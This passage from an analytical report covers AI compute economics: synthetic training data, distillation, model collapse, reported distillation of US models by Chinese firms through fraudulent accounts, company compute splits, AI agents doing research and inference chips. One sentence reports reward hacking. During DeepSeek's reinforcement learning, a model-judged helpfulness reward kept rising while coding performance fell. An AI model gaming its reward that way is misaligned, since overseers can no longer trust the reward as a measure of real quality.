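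Those student models were tiny, but developers already use the method for large models. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active per token. DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of its training data, including about 6.5 trillion of rewritten web text, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 800 billion of code. Arcee trained the model on 17 trillion tokens from a mixture of 20 trillion. Sirovatka and colleagues judge the data by the finished model's benchmark scores, so the evidence that synthetic text itself helps comes mostly from the smaller experiments.

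### Problems, reasoning traces and agent sessions

In post-training, developers can often filter the output more strictly because a program can check it. They give a model existing problems, documents or code and ask it to write a new problem with a solution and, for programming, a set of tests. Software then runs the tests or compares several independent solutions, and discards problems without a consistent answer. A student model can train on the problems and solutions, or attempt the problems itself during reinforcement learning.

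To collect reasoning traces, developers start with problems whose answers they know. The model attempts each problem several times, and a checker discards the failures, a method called rejection sampling. Developers then train a student model to predict the successful traces token by token, which is called supervised fine-tuning.

DeepSeek used this method between two stages of R1's reinforcement learning. It saved good reasoning traces from an intermediate version of the model and added other material, such as writing tasks, to make about 800,000 samples. It then went back to the pre-trained base model, fine-tuned it on the samples for two or three passes, and ran the second stage of reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, producing the fine-tuning data took 5,000 of the project's 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, or about 3%. At the decoding rate StepFun cites for DeepSeek-V3, 5,000 hours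 would generate about 42 billion tokens. That is about 52,000 tokens for each sample DeepSeek kept, enough for several long attempts per sample.

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the same 800,000 samples. The resulting models outperformed the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

To train agents, developers save whole sessions, including the model's messages, its commands and the results that came back. They discard sessions that fail a final test or that another model judges poor. The student model usually learns to produce the messages and commands but not the results, which come from the environment. A company with many users can also start from those users' sessions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Xiaomi saved programming sessions between customers and its own MiMo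 models, then ran them through Anthropic's Claude to produce better training data. Xiaomi allegedly also had Claude rebuild the programming environments from the transcripts and judge the quality of some answers.

### What generation costs compared with training

Suppose a teacher with N active parameters generates text, a filter keeps a share s of the tokens, and a student with M active parameters trains once on the D tokens that remain. By the usual rules,

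$$C_{\text{generation}}=\frac{2ND}{s}\qquad C_{\text{training}}=6MD\qquad \frac{C_{\text{generation}}}{C_{\text{training}}}=\frac{N}{3Ms}$$

The next table gives this ratio for several teachers and filters.

| Teacher's size relative to student | All tokens kept | A tenth kept | A hundredth kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.03 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Same size | 0.3 | 3 | 33 |
| Three times | 1 | 10 | 100 |
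| Ten times | 3 | 33 | 333 |

If all the generated text is kept, generation and training take equal compute when the teacher is three times the student's size. If the filter keeps only a tenth of the text, generation with the same models takes ten times as much compute as training. At the illustrative utilisation rates from the previous section, 10% for generation and 40% for training, the ratio of generation to training is four times higher in chip time than in compute.

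Rewriting web pages takes relatively little compute because small models do it well. *BeyondWeb* (2025) found that rewriting models with 8 billion parameters were only marginally better than those with 3 billion, and *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* found little gain above 1 billion for most prompts. A 3-billion-parameter model would need about 5 × 10²² FLOP to write 8 trillion tokens, or 4% of the 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to pre-train Trinity Large. Even at a quarter of the chip utilisation achieved in pre-training, the writing would take only about 14% as much chip time. Reading the source pages takes additional compute, but the chip can do that efficiently as prefill.

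A model this small also fits on one chip, so the work doesn't need fast links between chips. DatologyAI's software ran on clusters with various types of GPU. A company short of the best chips can therefore do this work on older or weaker ones, which makes this work a poor reason to single out any particular chip for export controls.

Reasoning traces take more compute to generate because they need a strong teacher and a strict filter. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so generating data for the 1.5-billion-parameter student took about 8 times as much compute as one training pass if DeepSeek kept every token, and 82 times if it kept a tenth. But one dataset can train many students, and the six smaller models have 132.5 billion parameters in total. Training them all for two and a half passes each took as much compute as generating the data if DeepSeek kept about 4% of the tokens.

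### Better models as writers of training data

A better model can write better data for its successor because it needs fewer attempts for each correct solution and solves some problems that its predecessor never did. The successor trains on these solutions and can then attempt harder problems. The data adds only the checker's judgement of which attempts were right, since the model could already have produced any of them. DeepSeek did one round of this process when it trained the base model on samples from the intermediate version of R1.

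The loop seems much weaker for rewritten web text. *BeyondWeb* found that the quality of the rewriting model did not predict the quality of the data it produced, so using a better model may improve the data little.

*Spend Wisely* (2025) ran the loop on mathematics problems, using a reward model to filter the solutions. When each round used the same amount of data, the model improved at first and then got worse. When the amount increased each round, performance mostly kept rising, although very extensive fine-tuning still caused some decline. One schedule doubled the data every round, and ten doublings would multiply it about a thousandfold. If larger models behave the same way, a developer needs rapidly growing inference capacity to keep the loop going.

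### Errors, loss of variety and model collapse

The next model learns any errors that pass the filter. As with repeated attempts, a checker can catch 95% of wrong answers and still leave about half the accepted ones wrong if the teacher solves the problem only 5% of the time. Errors are therefore most common among the hardest problems, where the student has the most to learn.

A biased checker does more harm than a careless one because it accepts the same kind of mistake every time. DeepSeek had this problem during reinforcement learning when it used a model to judge how helpful answers were. The reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analysed the problem in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. Whether filtered data helped depended on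 the checker's bias, its strictness and the amount of synthetic data.

Filtering also reduces variety. In 16 attempts, a problem the model solves 90% of the time yields about 14 correct traces on average, while a problem it solves 5% of the time yields fewer than one. Developers can limit the number of traces per problem, but they can't recover material the model never generated. If a fact appears in one document in a thousand, a random sample of a thousand documents has a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on a sample that misses the fact won't learn it or pass it on.

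When this happens over many generations of models, performance can degrade badly, which researchers call model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train exclusively on synthetic data. A bell curve shows why. If each generation estimates the variance from 100 samples of the previous generation's curve, the standard maximum-likelihood estimate is on average 1% too low. After 100 generations, the expected variance falls to 37% of the original.

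Whether models collapse depends heavily on whether developers keep the old data. As *Position* (2025) explains, if each generation's output replaces the previous training set, the real data disappears after one round. If the new output is added instead, the real share shrinks gradually and is still 10% after nine synthetic rounds of equal size. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proved that accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the real share approaches zero, under standard statistical assumptions and with enough samples per round. The number of samples needed grows only slowly with the number of rounds. The paper also constructed artificial cases that break these assumptions, in which collapse can happen arbitrarily fast. Some researchers argue instead that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share falls towards zero.

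Much of this theory concerns unfiltered output, but developers usually filter it before use. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset performed substantially better than unverified synthetic data and, in some settings, better than the full human-written dataset. Developers who rewrite web pages also keep drawing on outside text, because each rewrite starts from a source document and they mix in ordinary web text. Collapse is therefore unlikely to stop developers from using synthetic data in these ways. The risk is greater for open-ended writing, where no reliable checker exists and each new model may learn mostly from the previous model's output.

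### Training on another company's model

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 into the six smaller models, and many companies do the same to make cheaper versions of their products. A developer can also send prompts to a rival's model over the internet and train on the answers. The inference then runs on the rival's chips, so the developer gets the data without owning or importing that hardware.

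Some Chinese companies can buy access to American models legally. 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google confirmed supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. US export rules did not prohibit these sales. Chip controls therefore leave Chinese companies a way to obtain model output, though the purchases don't show that the subsidiaries trained models on it. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries, and its 2026 disclosures concern companies that allegedly gained access through fraudulent accounts.

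### What US companies disclosed in 2026

In February, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. That month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had made another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to 台灣產經新聞網.

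Anthropic published larger figures in September:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, more than | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

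The two figures for Alibaba overlap in time, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Also, not every exchange is a new training example. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up text it had already collected, while Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude.

The US government went further that month, when the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory accusing six companies of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024 and calling distillation the core of their development strategy. The advisory's list of models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 is hard to accept as written, because it includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both came out more than six months after R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later updates, but not for the original R1, which it released in January 2025.

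### Replies from the accused

Most of the replies came from the Chinese government. In July the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations lacked evidence and that they applied a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It did not name those companies. In September the ministry called the US advisory "groundless" and a pretext for monopoly, according to Citizen Digital's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*. Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* reports that the six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that the Foreign Ministry did not answer the allegations against individual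 companies either.

In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable model to develop its new Kimi K3. Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Outside researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence for the allegation (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

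Xia's timing argument is a good reason to doubt that Fable contributed much to K3, but it doesn't rule out distillation from older Claude models. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot sent its requests mainly to Opus, an older line of models. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and supports export controls, and outsiders can't inspect the account records behind its figures. Still, OpenAI reported similar conduct by DeepSeek, and no company has publicly disputed Anthropic's numbers in detail. Large-scale collection therefore probably took place, but how much it improved the Chinese models is unknown.

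### How much compute distillation saves

Anthropic doesn't say how many tokens the exchanges contained. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 2,000 output tokens, they totaled about 300 billion. At the rate StepFun cites for DeepSeek-V3, sixteen chips could generate that much in three months. Even if Claude needed ten times as much chip time per token, 160 chips would be enough. Alibaba could easily have generated that much text itself, but it couldn't have used its own chips to get text from a stronger model, which reflects all the pre-training and reinforcement learning that Anthropic had paid for.

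Anthropic argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because extracting capabilities at scale requires advanced chips. The compute needed for fine-tuning gives this argument little support. Training a model with 37 billion active parameters once on 300 billion tokens takes about 7 × 10²² FLOP, roughly as much as R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek completed on 512 H800s in just over eight days. The argument is stronger for the other stages, because a company still needs chips to pre-train a base model good enough to learn from the traces, to continue with reinforcement learning, and to serve the finished model.

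Distillation also works only if a rival has already built a stronger model and made its outputs accessible. Suppliers can make those outputs less useful, as Anthropic now does by having Claude summarise its reasoning before responding, so that anyone who collects the answers gets less of the original reasoning to train on.

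## How AI companies divide their compute

AI companies rarely publish how much of their compute goes to serving users and how much to developing models. Outside researchers estimate the split from power capacity, reported spending and stock-market filings. By these estimates, serving users took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and smaller shares at three other companies. Research took most of the rest, and the training runs behind released models took little. Some of the research compute was also used for inference.

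### Serving users and developing models

OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. Epoch AI assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. As a check, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion by rental prices, which gives 1.64 million.

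Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference for users. R&D took a larger share in 2024, nearly three quarters, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $5 billion for that year's R&D compute and a reported cloud bill of $6.8 billion.

Epoch AI has also collected spending figures for three other companies. Zhipu appears in them under its international name, Z.ai.

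| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference for users | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Zhipu, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The figures for the two Chinese companies are the most reliable, because both had to publish accounts before listing their shares in January 2026. Anthropic's come from press reports of its projections. Epoch AI derived the company's inference cost from a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion, and calls the result somewhat speculative. Zhipu's 5% probably reflects a lack of customers more than a research strategy, since its revenue for the half-year was only $27 million.

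These splits are already old, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a 2026 split between R&D and serving users. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). That is more than its reported cloud bill for all of 2025. Its spending has grown faster than OpenAI's, which has roughly tripled each year.

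H100-equivalents are also a poor measure of inference capacity, because Epoch AI calculates them from peak 8-bit arithmetic. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, although it generates long reasoning traces faster on some models. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through tasks with tools) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of 8-bit compute therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier, an increase that a count of H100-equivalents would have missed.

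### Final training runs

Training the models that AI companies release takes up less than half of their R&D compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the cost of final runs, which include both the pre-training and post-training of released models. The remaining R&D compute goes to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that are never released.

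For MiniMax and Zhipu, they took a year of R&D compute spending from the companies' filings and matched it with the models released in the year starting one quarter later. They then converted each model's training compute into dollars:

$$\text{cost}=\frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP/s}\times\text{utilisation}\times 3600}\times\text{price per chip-hour}$$

They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and ran 50,000 simulations to propagate the uncertainty to the final estimates. The OpenAI figure comes from Epoch AI's earlier work.

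| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2% (90% interval 6.4% to 23.5%), but this is too low because the R&D total still includes research on Hailuo. The cost of reinforcement learning is also uncertain. The article's main text assumes 5–20% utilisation, but its appendix uses 1–10%, which would make the same training more expensive.

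The estimates also measure spending rather than operations performed. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers need time to fix them, so final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending. But the estimates put final runs at only 10–20% of spending, so the difference would have to be large for them to account for most of the operations.

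Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively more on final runs, since they can copy methods that others have already tested. MiniMax fits this pattern and Zhipu doesn't, but three companies are too few to test the prediction. If OpenAI's ratio in 2025 was similar to its ratio in 2024, final runs used about 5% of all its compute. Rules based on the size of individual training runs would therefore cover a small part of a leading company's compute use.

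### What counts as inference

In the even split at OpenAI, inference includes only running models for users. Company budgets group compute by purpose, so reinforcement learning rollouts and synthetic data generation fall under R&D, even though both use a model to generate outputs, which is inference. "Inference share" can therefore mean either the share of compute used to serve users or the share used to generate model outputs for any purpose.

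A hypothetical company uses 100 units of chip time, with 50 spent on users and 50 on R&D, a split like OpenAI's in 2025. Within R&D, 6 units run agents that help its researchers, 5 generate synthetic data and 20 go to reinforcement learning. Rollouts take 60% of the reinforcement learning, or 12 units, a share within the range of the measurements described earlier. The other 27 units of R&D consist of 8 for model updates in reinforcement learning and 19 for pre-training and other training.

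| What the company counts as inference | Inference share |
|---|---|
| Serving users | 50% |
| The above and research agents | 56% |
| The above and synthetic data | 61% |
| The above and rollouts | 73% |
| All of these, measured in FLOP instead of chip time | 40% |

The last row assumes, as before, that inference uses 10% of a chip's arithmetic capacity and training uses 40%. The same company could therefore report that inference takes 73% of its chip time or 40% of its arithmetic. All of these figures are correct, but only the 23 units of inference inside R&D measure what inference contributes to building new models, and no company publishes that number.

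The two companies' figures also probably differ in whether they count chips at cloud partners. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that OpenAI's capacity figures probably exclude. Epoch AI estimates that these chips could equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Including them could raise OpenAI's inference share from 50% to as much as 60%. Anthropic pays for the equivalent chips at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so its 40% share already includes them. The gap between the two companies may therefore be wider than these shares suggest.

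*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log the GPU-hours and type of every job, separating R&D, inference for customers, inference for staff, and monitoring. This would show how much compute goes to research agents. But the sample log puts work on reinforcement-learning environments under R&D, so an outsider would still need a finer breakdown to see how much of that compute was spent generating rollouts. Dean and Larsen designed the categories to verify a slowdown in capabilities research, for which the purpose of a job matters more than the operation it performs.

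### AI agents as research labour

Companies also use inference to do research. An AI agent can write the code for an experiment, run it, read the results and propose the next one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate, and people supervised the work, so it doesn't mean Claude could have replaced a quarter of the researchers.

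The same post put AI-driven R&D at about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If that figure includes the experiments the agents started, running the agents themselves took less than 12%. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, use would grow more than 4,000-fold in a year, so the growth can't last long. But it shows how quickly a company can shift chips to this purpose.

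Once agents can do useful research, a company can get more research labour by adding inference capacity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on racks of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Dividing the paper's worldwide totals by the number of racks gives a rough average of about 125,000 output tokens per second per rack when each request has 25,000 tokens of input, a typical length for agentic coding. If each agent writes 35 tokens per second, one rack can run about 3,600 agents at once. With 128,000 tokens of input per request, it can run about 300.

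Hiring can't expand a research staff that fast, so Somala thought a small lead in inference capacity could compound. Better agents find improvements that make the next agents more capable or let them run on less compute, and the same chips then supply more labour. How far this goes depends on whether thousands of agents find different things and on what they need besides the compute to generate their own tokens. If they all try the same ideas, the last thousand add little.

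### Why experiments may limit the gain

Human researchers and AI agents both need compute to test their ideas. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speedup in engineering produces only a 1.15- to 1.2-fold speedup in AI progress. The effect is smaller because engineering is only one part of research labour. Better algorithms depend on compute for experiments as well as labour, and progress also comes from larger training runs and more data.

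METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and that it tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1- to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other companies' models.

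Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replied that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli used a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress depends on research labour L, human or AI, and R&D compute K:

$$\text{software progress}\propto L^{0.55}\,K^{0.45}$$

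With compute fixed, doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If compute also doubles, twice as much labour is enough, and compute accounts for 45% of the speedup. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. That can be true even if METR is right about training compute, because most R&D compute goes to experiments rather than the training runs that produce released models.

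Outsiders can't resolve the dispute from what Anthropic has allowed METR to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that the redactions include METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

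Greenblatt's formula assumes that labour can always make up for missing compute to some extent. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested that assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They used a standard economic model with constant elasticity of substitution:

$$Y=\left(a\,L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-a)\,K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

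Y is research output, a is the weight on labour, and the elasticity σ measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. When compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to salaries, a cost-conscious company increases its compute per researcher by σ%. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either limits how much the other can contribute.

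Whitfill and Wu's baseline version counts total research compute and gives a σ of about 2.6. Their other version counts the experiments a company can afford at the scale of the largest current models, and gives a σ of roughly zero. The estimates conflict because models grew so much. A unit of compute became far cheaper relative to a researcher, and companies bought far more of it, which looks like substitution. But frontier-sized experiments became more expensive, and companies did not replace them with researchers.

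The choice of σ greatly affects how much adding AI researchers speeds up research. The next table shows how much the rate of research rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed, with a = 0.55. A σ of 1 corresponds to Greenblatt's formula, and a σ of 0.5 is an intermediate case.

| Elasticity σ | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 (baseline estimate) | 5.1 times | no limit |
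| 1 | 3.5 times | no limit |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2.2 times |
| 0 (frontier-experiments estimate) | no gain | no gain |

Data from four companies over eleven years are too limited to show which of these versions is right. The frontier-experiments version is right only if researchers can't learn much from small models. Some improvements show their value only at scale, as larger batches did in experiments by Khatri and colleagues. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that such cases weaken the argument for runaway progress from software alone, but thinks the effect is small. Companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and over so short a period little of the measured gain comes from growth in scale. Researchers also test many things that don't need frontier-sized runs, so a σ of exactly zero is hard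 to believe.

Even if experiments limit the pace of research, inference chips are still useful for it, because reinforcement learning experiments consist largely of generating rollouts. Pre-training experiments need arithmetic throughput. Agents and experiments also compete for a company's chips. Under Greenblatt's formula, if agents did all the labour and their output was proportional to the compute spent on them, a company would progress fastest by giving them 55% of its R&D compute. Anthropic gave them 12% in July, which suggests that this use could still grow several-fold if agents take over more of the work.

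### Kaplan on algorithms and compute

In the December 2026 post that accompanied Anthropic's loss curve, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the 2026 models took under 10²⁶ FLOP to train. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

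An outside estimate supports a somewhat weaker version of the first claim. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. By these estimates, algorithms account for slightly more than half of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Kaplan has seen internal data that Epoch AI hasn't, and algorithms may have contributed more at Anthropic than elsewhere.

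His two statements about compute are consistent if final training runs are counted separately from research. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 25% utilisation takes about 112 million H100-hours at 16-bit precision. At $2 an hour, that costs about $225 million, or 2% of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. The 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could finish the run in about four days. A run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure Vladimir Nesov considers for Claude Fable 5.0 in his reply to backslashN, would take about 12 days.

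The rest of the fleet is therefore free for other work, including serving users, testing algorithms and training models that the company does not release. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's curve includes three of these models, from August, September and November 2026. Their training counts as R&D compute, but an estimate based on released models would leave it out.

Compute may also cause some of the algorithmic progress. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that investment in compute produces better algorithms as a by-product. On that assumption, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete will grow more slowly if compute growth slows, and software alone can't cause runaway improvement. Both conclusions depend heavily on the assumption, which the paper doesn't establish.

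By Kaplan's figures, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below California's threshold, which makes it harder to govern AI through the size of training runs. backslashN sees this as a problem for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller and less visible ones could train dangerous models. But a newcomer with $225 million could repeat one of these training runs only if it already knew the methods, which Anthropic found through experiments that used much more compute.

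### Signs of shortage and surplus

Evidence from the spring of 2026 pointed to a shortage of inference capacity, which would give an advantage to companies that already had chips. Hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic cut users' quotas at peak hours and agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of a competitor's data centre, xAI's Colossus 1, and part of another. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies weren't buying enough compute to meet demand, even though capital spending was heading for nearly $700 billion that year.

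Epoch AI's study of a possible compute crunch compared supply and demand directly. It calculated how long Blackwell chips would take over prefill and decode with Kimi K2.6, then corrected the result against 111 real test runs. At the end of 2025, all the Blackwell chips sold so far, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could generate these amounts:

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second, worldwide |
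|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Epoch AI expected this supply to grow 3.4-fold a year, while token use at Google and across all providers was growing about tenfold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply would roughly triple each year. The starting ratio is much less certain. One estimate puts worldwide use at about 5 billion tokens per second. If all of these were output tokens and each request had 25,000 tokens of input, the chips could barely serve them, and demand would overtake supply within about two months. If most were input tokens, as is probably the case at Google, capacity would be at least 13 times what was needed, and demand would take more than two years to overtake it.

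Epoch AI believes Kimi K2.6 is much smaller than GPT-5.5, so the same chips would generate fewer tokens from a leading closed model. But companies keep finding ways to do the same task with smaller models and fewer tokens. The calculation also assumes every Blackwell chip serves users, although about half of OpenAI's compute went to R&D. It is therefore better evidence of a coming shortage for large models with long inputs than of a general shortage of tokens.

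By November 2026, The Information had reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates, which are hard to reconcile with a general shortage of computing power at that time. Falling rates alone would be weak evidence, since the rent for an H100 fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to just over $2 in 2024, while OpenAI was quadrupling its computing power. Unsold servers are stronger evidence because they mean that some suppliers couldn't find buyers at their asking price.

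The spring and autumn evidence may describe different months, chips and customers. Suppliers add capacity in large blocks, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a shortage in May doesn't rule out a surplus in November. Companies that need thousands of closely linked recent chips may also struggle to find them while smaller or older servers go unused. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so they can still outbid other users for more, as Anthropic did for Colossus 1, if someone is willing to sell.

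## Which chips suit inference, and what limits their supply

Which chip suits inference depends on the task, because reading prompts, generating text in bulk and answering one user quickly have different bottlenecks. In 2026 Google and Nvidia each announced a chip specialised for generating text, but the best general-purpose systems are also much cheaper per token than older chips. Most of these designs depend on memory from the same three manufacturers.

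### Matching jobs to hardware

Pre-training mainly needs arithmetic and fast links between chips. Each chip applies the weights it reads to many tokens at once, so memory bandwidth rarely limits its speed. But thousands of chips have to combine their results before every update, and a slow link or failed chip can delay all the others. Google's training chip, the TPU 8t, therefore connects 9,600 chips in one group. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat gives a target of more than 97% productive computing time, because at this scale each lost percentage point can add days to training.

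Prefill also needs arithmetic, but one server or rack can usually process a prompt without using the rest of the data centre. For AI agents, memory capacity can replace much of this arithmetic. An agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step, and the chips have already processed nearly all of it. If the KV cache from earlier steps is still in memory, the chips can skip that part.

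*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replayed recorded sessions with the programming agent Claude Code on open models. In its tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and only 413 output tokens. If the chips have 95% of the input in their caches, they need to process 4,400 tokens instead of 88,000. Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips had room for about 43 million cached tokens, compared with 22 million on eight B200s. The B300 has only 50% more memory, but the model's weights take up the same space on both, so the space left for caches roughly doubles.

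For rollouts and synthetic data, the developer needs many tokens at a low price and can accept slow generation of each text. Memory capacity matters most because it limits the batch size, followed by memory bandwidth, although arithmetic speed can become the limit with large batches of short texts. Large mixture-of-experts models also need fast links between chips.

Users and agents waiting for an answer need each token quickly, so operators run small batches, and bandwidth per user matters most. Once an operator splits the model across many chips, the delay before a message arrives matters more than how much data a link can carry.

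### Five current designs compared

The next table compares five designs with the older H100. Its fifth column applies the roofline rule to a dense model, ignoring caches. It gives the batch size at which arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights:

$$b=\frac{C\,w}{2B}$$

C is the peak arithmetic rate, B the memory bandwidth and w the number of bytes per weight.

| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Peak arithmetic, thousand trillion FLOP/s | Batch size at balance | Chips in one fast-linked group |
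|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 2.0 (8-bit) | 295 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 17.5 (8-bit) | 456 | 72 |
| Google TPU 8t | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s | 12.6 (4-bit) | 483 | 9,600 |
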